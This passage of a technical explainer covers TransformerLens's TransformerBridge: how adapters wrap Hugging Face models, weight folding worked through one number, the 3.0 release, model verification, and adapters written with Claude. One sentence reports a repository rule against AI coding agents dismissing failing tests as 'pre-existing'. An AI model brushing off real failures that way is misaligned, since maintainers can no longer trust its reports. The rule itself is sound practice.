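Other developers avoided these faults by leaving the published model as it was. NNsight, which Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), lets a researcher read and change activations inside any PyTorch model, including those from Hugging Face. But each model keeps its own internal names, so a researcher has to edit an experiment before running it on a second model. For example, GPT-2's first attention layer is `transformer.h.0.attn`, and Llama's is `model.layers.0.self_attn`. *NNsight and NDIF* also compares NNsight's speed with that of TransformerLens, but its figures are for HookedTransformer because TransformerBridge did not exist yet.

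In *nnterp* (November 2025), Clément Dumas argued that TransformerLens gave model components consistent names but required manual work for every architecture and introduced numerical mismatches with the original models, while NNsight kept the original behaviour but had no standard names. His library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of NNsight that standardises the names across models and includes tests that users can run on their own models.

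Dumas also pointed out that relying on Hugging Face's code is risky because Hugging Face can change it. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers, a layer in many models returned a tuple, a short list whose first item was the activations for every text in the batch. From 4.54, it returned the activations directly. Code that took the first item still ran but got only the first text's activations, so experiments broke without an error message.

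HookedTransformer was largely protected from this kind of change because it ran models with TransformerLens's own code, whereas a wrapper relies on Hugging Face's code. When the TransformerLens developers adapted the library to version 5 of Hugging Face Transformers in early 2026, for example, they had to update the expected shape of an activation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Wrapping is still better for most users, since TransformerLens has to keep up with Hugging Face instead of reproducing everything Hugging Face publishes, but it makes tests against each new Hugging Face release essential.

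### How TransformerBridge works

TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face's own model and uses the same component names for every architecture. A user loads GPT-2 with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")`. The library looks up the architecture in the model's configuration file and selects the matching adapter. Hugging Face's code then builds the model and loads the published weights.

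TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes an adapter as a Python class that defines three things: settings, such as the number of attention heads; a map from standard names to Hugging Face's parts; and rules for reshaping weights that Hugging Face stores in a different layout. For Llama, the map links `blocks.0.attn` to `model.layers.0.self_attn`. TransformerLens' *Contributing* calls writing an adapter "mostly bookkeeping" and suggests copying from an existing one.

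The bridge uses the map to wrap each part of the model, adding a hook point where activations enter (`hook_in`) and another where they leave (`hook_out`). Hugging Face's code then runs the model as usual, and the activations pass through the hooks. Calls such as `run_with_cache` work as before.

HookedTransformer let researchers start a run partway through a model by supplying the activations for a middle layer, but the bridge raises an error if they try this. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, Hugging Face controls the loop over layers, and starting partway through would mean altering its internals.

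The bridge still reimplements some model code. Interpretability researchers want to see steps inside the attention layer that Hugging Face's code may not expose, so for many architectures the bridge recomputes attention in its own shared code. When the developers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in summer 2026, they found that this code applied rotary embeddings the way Llama does, which is wrong for ERNIE and threw some logits off by as much as 13.6. They corrected the shared code. For models that fit it badly, they leave the attention calculation to Hugging Face and accept fewer hook points.

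The developers check each adapter by running the same text through the bridge and the plain Hugging Face model. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and they treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious, according to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*. Rounding can also produce a small gap, so they suggest repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but doesn't shrink the error from a real bug. To locate a bug, the contributor compares the two models layer by layer until they first disagree. The most common cause on the developers' list is a mismatch in the rotary embeddings, which also went wrong in Llama 3.1.

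### Weight processing, worked on one number

A researcher who moves an old notebook to TransformerBridge may get different activations even when both versions of the model are correct. HookedTransformer processed a model's weights by default when loading it, and the bridge does not.

The most important step is folding. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model normalises the numbers to a standard size, multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The layer then multiplies the result by its weights and adds a bias. For example, if one coordinate has a normalised value of 0.4, a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, the scaled and shifted value is 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 1.8. With a weight of 3 and a bias of 0.5, the layer's output is 1.8 × 3 + 0.5 = 5.9.

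Folding moves the scale and shift into the next layer. The weight becomes 3 × 2 = 6 and the bias becomes 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the output is 0.4 × 6 + 3.5 = 5.9, as before.

| | Value read at the hook | Next weight | Next bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before folding | 1.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| After folding | 0.4 | 6 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

Folding simplifies some analyses because it combines everything the model learned about reading that coordinate into one weight and one bias. But it also changes the value a hook reads at the output of the normalisation step from 1.8 to 0.4. A researcher who copied a threshold of 1 from an old notebook would reach the opposite conclusion about this coordinate without seeing an error.

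HookedTransformer also centred some weights by default. One of these centring steps subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits.

The bridge keeps Hugging Face's weights as published, so its activations and logits can be compared directly with the original model's. Allowing that comparison was the purpose of wrapping the model, and processing the weights by default would have prevented it. Anyone who needs the values that earlier versions produced can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The developers recommend it for methods such as direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of the model raises or lowers a token's logit.

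Besides restoring the weights, the call gives some activations their old shape. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the call splits the combined output of the attention heads by head again, which for GPT-2 small means 12 rows of 64 numbers instead of one row of 768.

The documentation is inconsistent about the old hook names. The migration guide presents `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` as an alias that works on any bridge, but the *compatibility mode* documentation says such aliases exist only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The safe choice for using the old names with the original weights is `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)`.

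### From proof of concept to release

Meyer already had a working proof of concept when he asked for funding on Manifund in 2025. He planned to spend two months bringing it to beta, and to release version 3.0 once he had tested all the reasonable uses of the library. In a later comment he reported that the beta was out and covered 90% of those uses. The beta could in theory load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in version 2. He had decided to keep it in beta until it covered "absolutely all use cases".

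Larson released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, after what he described as more than a year of work. It lacked four options of the old loading call. The most serious loss was `n_devices`, which split a model too large for one GPU across several. Multi-GPU support had still been experimental in version 2.14.0, but without it some researchers could not load their models at all. `first_n_layers`, which Joel Burget had contributed in version 2.5.0, loaded only the early part of a model to save memory. `n_ctx` set the maximum length of a text, and `move_to_device` controlled whether the library moved the model to the chosen device.

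Researchers who depended on these options could keep using HookedTransformer, which works throughout 3.x. Larson intended to remove it in the next major version but wrote that the decision was not yet official. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* describes the removal as settled.

Releasing the new class while keeping HookedTransformer seems a better decision than waiting for complete coverage, provided that the developers add the missing options before they remove the old class. Waiting would have kept the new class in beta for months longer, and most users did not need those options.

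DepScope's *transformer lens* page lists version 3.1.0 by 30 April, less than two weeks after 3.0. By June, the bridge's loading call accepted `n_devices` and `n_ctx`, along with Hugging Face's options for dividing a model between graphics cards. It still lacked `first_n_layers` and `move_to_device`, although users can move a loaded model with a separate call. The loading call also lets users override Hugging Face's settings, which may be enough to load fewer layers. Around August, the developers added a set of multi-GPU tests and fixed several bugs.

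In the June README, the developers wrote that their standard verification suite did not cover Mamba models, which process text without attention, but the suite covered them by September.

### Supported and verified models

Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release, while Larson put version 2.0 at roughly two dozen model families. A model counts as supported if the library has an adapter for its architecture, so the increase in models is less impressive than it sounds. One adapter covers every retrained version of Llama on Hugging Face, and the developers build their list by searching the site for such models.

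"Verified" means that somebody has run that particular model through the tests. These check that its outputs match Hugging Face's, the hooks work, weight processing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the generated text is reasonable. The developers test text quality only in English, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*.

In July 2026 the list had 15,585 supported models, of which 1,109 (about 7%) were verified. An unverified model may well work, especially if it is a retrained copy of a verified one. Size is a bigger concern, because the developers ran the July tests on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of around 10 billion parameters. For some larger models, they tested only a tiny version of the same design, often with random weights. Researchers can look up a model's status with `check_model_support`.

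### Adapters written with Claude

In April, Larson was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate the foundation of an adapter for a contributor to finish. He hoped eventually to automate the whole job. By September, the maintainers had added instructions for AI coding agents to the repository, including a rule against dismissing a failing test as "pre-existing". They had also merged a pull request containing dozens of adapters, with Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author. The README listed more than 50 architecture families in June and more than 140 in September.

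Writing an adapter is a good job for an AI system because most of the work is finding out how one model differs from those already supported, and developers can check the result automatically against Hugging Face. While working on the adapters, Claude and the maintainers found old bugs in shared code. For example, the wrappers stayed in training mode after loading, so any model with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, could give different outputs for the same input.

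But the automatic checks had gaps. A tiny stand-in for Arcee's Trinity models, with random weights, passed every test. On a real Trinity model with 6 billion parameters, folding raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87, although the model had passed the tests of its unprocessed outputs, hooks and generated text. The fault probably didn't appear in the stand-in because the normalisation scales of an untrained model are usually all 1, and folding a scale of 1 into the next weight changes nothing.

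A later review found that compatibility mode crashed on some of Z.ai's GLM models and gave slightly wrong probabilities for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. The only tests that turned compatibility mode on were comparisons with HookedTransformer, which the developers had skipped for this batch. They fixed both faults and added tests for them. Most of the new architectures have no HookedTransformer version to compare with, and after the next major release none will. The developers could instead compare each model's probabilities before and after processing, which should be the same.
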